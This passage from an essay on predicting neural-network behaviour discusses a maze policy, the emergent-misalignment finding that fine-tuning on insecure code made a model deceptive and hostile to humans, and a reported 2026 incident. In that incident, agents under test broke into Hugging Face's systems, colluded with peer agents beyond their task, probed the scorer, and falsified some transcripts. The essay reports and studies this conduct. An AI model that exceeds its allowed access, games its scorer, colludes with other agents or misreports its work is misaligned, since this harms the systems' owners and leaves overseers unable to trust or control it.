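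Turner's team also had its own theory, shard theory, which treats a network as a collection of goals that different situations activate. The team therefore had a stake in the answer when it judged the predictions. It also didn't find every mechanism. The later paper, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), reports that moving the real cheese still redirected the mouse better than any of the team's changes to the network did.

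Predictions about the mouse's behaviour are easier to check. It reached the cheese in 69% of the mazes where the routes parted. Turner's team fitted a formula to four distances that seemed to influence its choice, and the formula correctly predicted whether it would get the cheese in 83% of cases. In a re-analysis the following month, Peli Grietzer, a member of the team, found good evidence that the number of steps to the cheese and the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner mattered. The evidence for the straight-line distance from the mouse to the cheese was weak, although the team had predicted this effect from its theory. He concluded that the apparent effect of the fourth distance was a statistical artefact.

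One reader had answered ten questions about which distances would matter after accounting for the others. If only the three distances that survived Grietzer's analysis count as mattering, the reader's score is 0.29, slightly worse than saying 50% every time. But the reader had the right general idea, correctly expecting the mouse to favour cheese near itself or near the corner, and doubting that the mouse's own distance from the corner would matter. The poor score comes mainly from three other measures of how near the cheese was to the corner, each of which the reader rated at least 80% likely to matter. These measures overlap so much that the data could not support them all.

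### Training on bad code

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) reported a result that few people seem to have considered beforehand. They gave OpenAI's language model GPT-4o further training on examples in which the assistant provided code with security flaws and did not warn the user. The model then gave malicious advice, behaved deceptively and said that AI should enslave humans, in conversations unrelated to code.

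Before publishing, the team asked other researchers whether they could predict the result, without telling them that it had already happened. Owain Evans, who led the work, told 80,000 Hours that people in this "little survey" did not expect it, and that he knew of no theoretical argument that had predicted it. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* also describes the result as highly unexpected to the experts surveyed. Neither account gives a percentage, so the survey shows which way expectations leaned but can't be used to measure guidance.

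The finding is fairly secure, though the size of the effect varies. Other researchers have reproduced it in several models, and Evans later said in a talk that it was stronger in GPT-4.1, a newer model. Critics replied that the original team had picked test questions that brought out the effect, and that on these questions one openly available model gave misaligned answers only about 6% of the time. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) found that the models trained on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, unlike models trained to comply with them. So another natural guess, that the training removed the safeguards, does not adequately explain the effect.

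A better explanation is that training selects a character, an idea Marks and colleagues applied to the model that learned to cheat. It also fits Betley and colleagues' finding that the effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. This explanation can make the result seem like something anybody could have predicted.

The survey helps correct that feeling. If the experts thought of the model as a tool acquiring a narrow skill, their technical knowledge may have led them away from the right guess, and their ordinary sense of what people are like might have served them better. Nobody has tested this by asking people outside the field the same question. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, the 2026 version of the work, calls for a science of alignment that can predict when such effects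 will occur.

### What the agents were after

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Early public accounts described the agents as looking for the test's answers. This was a sensible guess, since the agents were taking a test and Hugging Face might have held the answers.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reached a different conclusion. They carried out the investigation for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and published it in August. In their judgment the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, the program that would mark their work, and were not primarily trying to steal answer keys. They give several kinds of evidence:

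- Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of a mistake in the test, and they had worked this out. They had little reason to look for a genuine solution.
- The agents already had the answers they were supposed to submit. Greenblatt says in his own summary that they had found a general way to cheat within four hours.
- In their written reasoning, they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained an answer and to reject one that they had got by cheating. They hoped that records of other tests at Hugging Face would reveal how it worked.
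- Their interest in Hugging Face fell when they found little there about the scorer, although many agents' runs also ended at about that time.

Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI had never switched on the check the agents were worried about, so an agent could have submitted its answer and passed. An observer who knew how the scorer worked but saw only the agents' actions would have been badly misled, because having a winning answer and not using it looks like indifference to winning. The agents' behavior makes sense only if we know what they expected the scorer to do. This was a practical case of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem of separating goals from mistakes, and the agents' written reasoning resolved it.

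A wish to pass the test does not explain everything the agents did. Of the 533 agents that had been in contact with one another for some hours beforehand, more than 90% joined the attack, even though they recognised that it was outside their task. Wijk and colleagues attribute this partly to the agents' general inclination to help their "peers". Some agents also took part in experiments that could ruin their own chances but might benefit the rest. Their participation is the best evidence for a cooperative motive, but it is not decisive, because the organisers often recruited agents that had little time left, and an agent that expects to fail anyway loses little by helping.

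Besides the agents' behaviour, the investigators had the reasoning from about 1,300 agent runs and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Reading these is more like reading a suspect's letters than guessing from his manner, so the case gives little support to intuition. The investigators also worked at OpenAI for only six days, relied heavily on AI programs that they call "often-unreliable" to read the material, and could not question the main model involved. About 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications by the agents. Written reasoning can also misdescribe what a model does, as Anthropic's model did when it explained how it added numbers. But what the agents wrote to themselves, told each other and did all point to the scorer as their motive, though the investigators say only that this "seemed" to be the main one.

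### Surprises and the guesses nobody reports

These cases are a biased sample because surprising results are easier to publish, so they may make people look worse at guessing about networks than they are. A team that trains a model on bad code and gets a model that writes bad code has little to report. When a model trained this way praised the enslavement of humanity, the team published the result in *Nature*. The history of science has the opposite bias, since historians mostly write about guesses that succeeded.

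Selective publication can make researchers' guesses look much worse than they are. Suppose researchers make 1,000 guesses about networks and 800 are right. If they publish half of the results that surprised them and one in fifty of those they expected, 100 wrong guesses and 16 right ones will appear in print. About 86% of the published guesses will be wrong, compared with 20% of all the guesses.

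Published research on the insides of networks is also biased towards the networks people manage to understand, which makes networks look more intelligible than they are. The rotation method is elegant and uses mathematics that already had a name, so researchers could recognise it once they saw the waves. If another network adds by an unnamed method unlike anything in a textbook, researchers may give up and report nothing. Zhong and colleagues' more complicated networks are some evidence that such cases exist, but not of how common they are.

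Correct guesses get published when they are alarming. Hubinger's and Barnett's proposals became well known because the experiments confirmed a worry. Nobody kept a list of the other misleading features that people suggested but that trained networks turned out not to use, so we can't say how many guesses were wrong.

Turner tried to limit this bias in the maze exercise. He promised to share the results whether or not they were impressive, and asked readers not to take the invitation as a hint that they were impressive. That makes the maze predictions the fairest sample among these cases, but they still come from a handful of volunteers answering questions about one network. The question writers had also already finished their first experiments and knew which possibilities were worth asking about.
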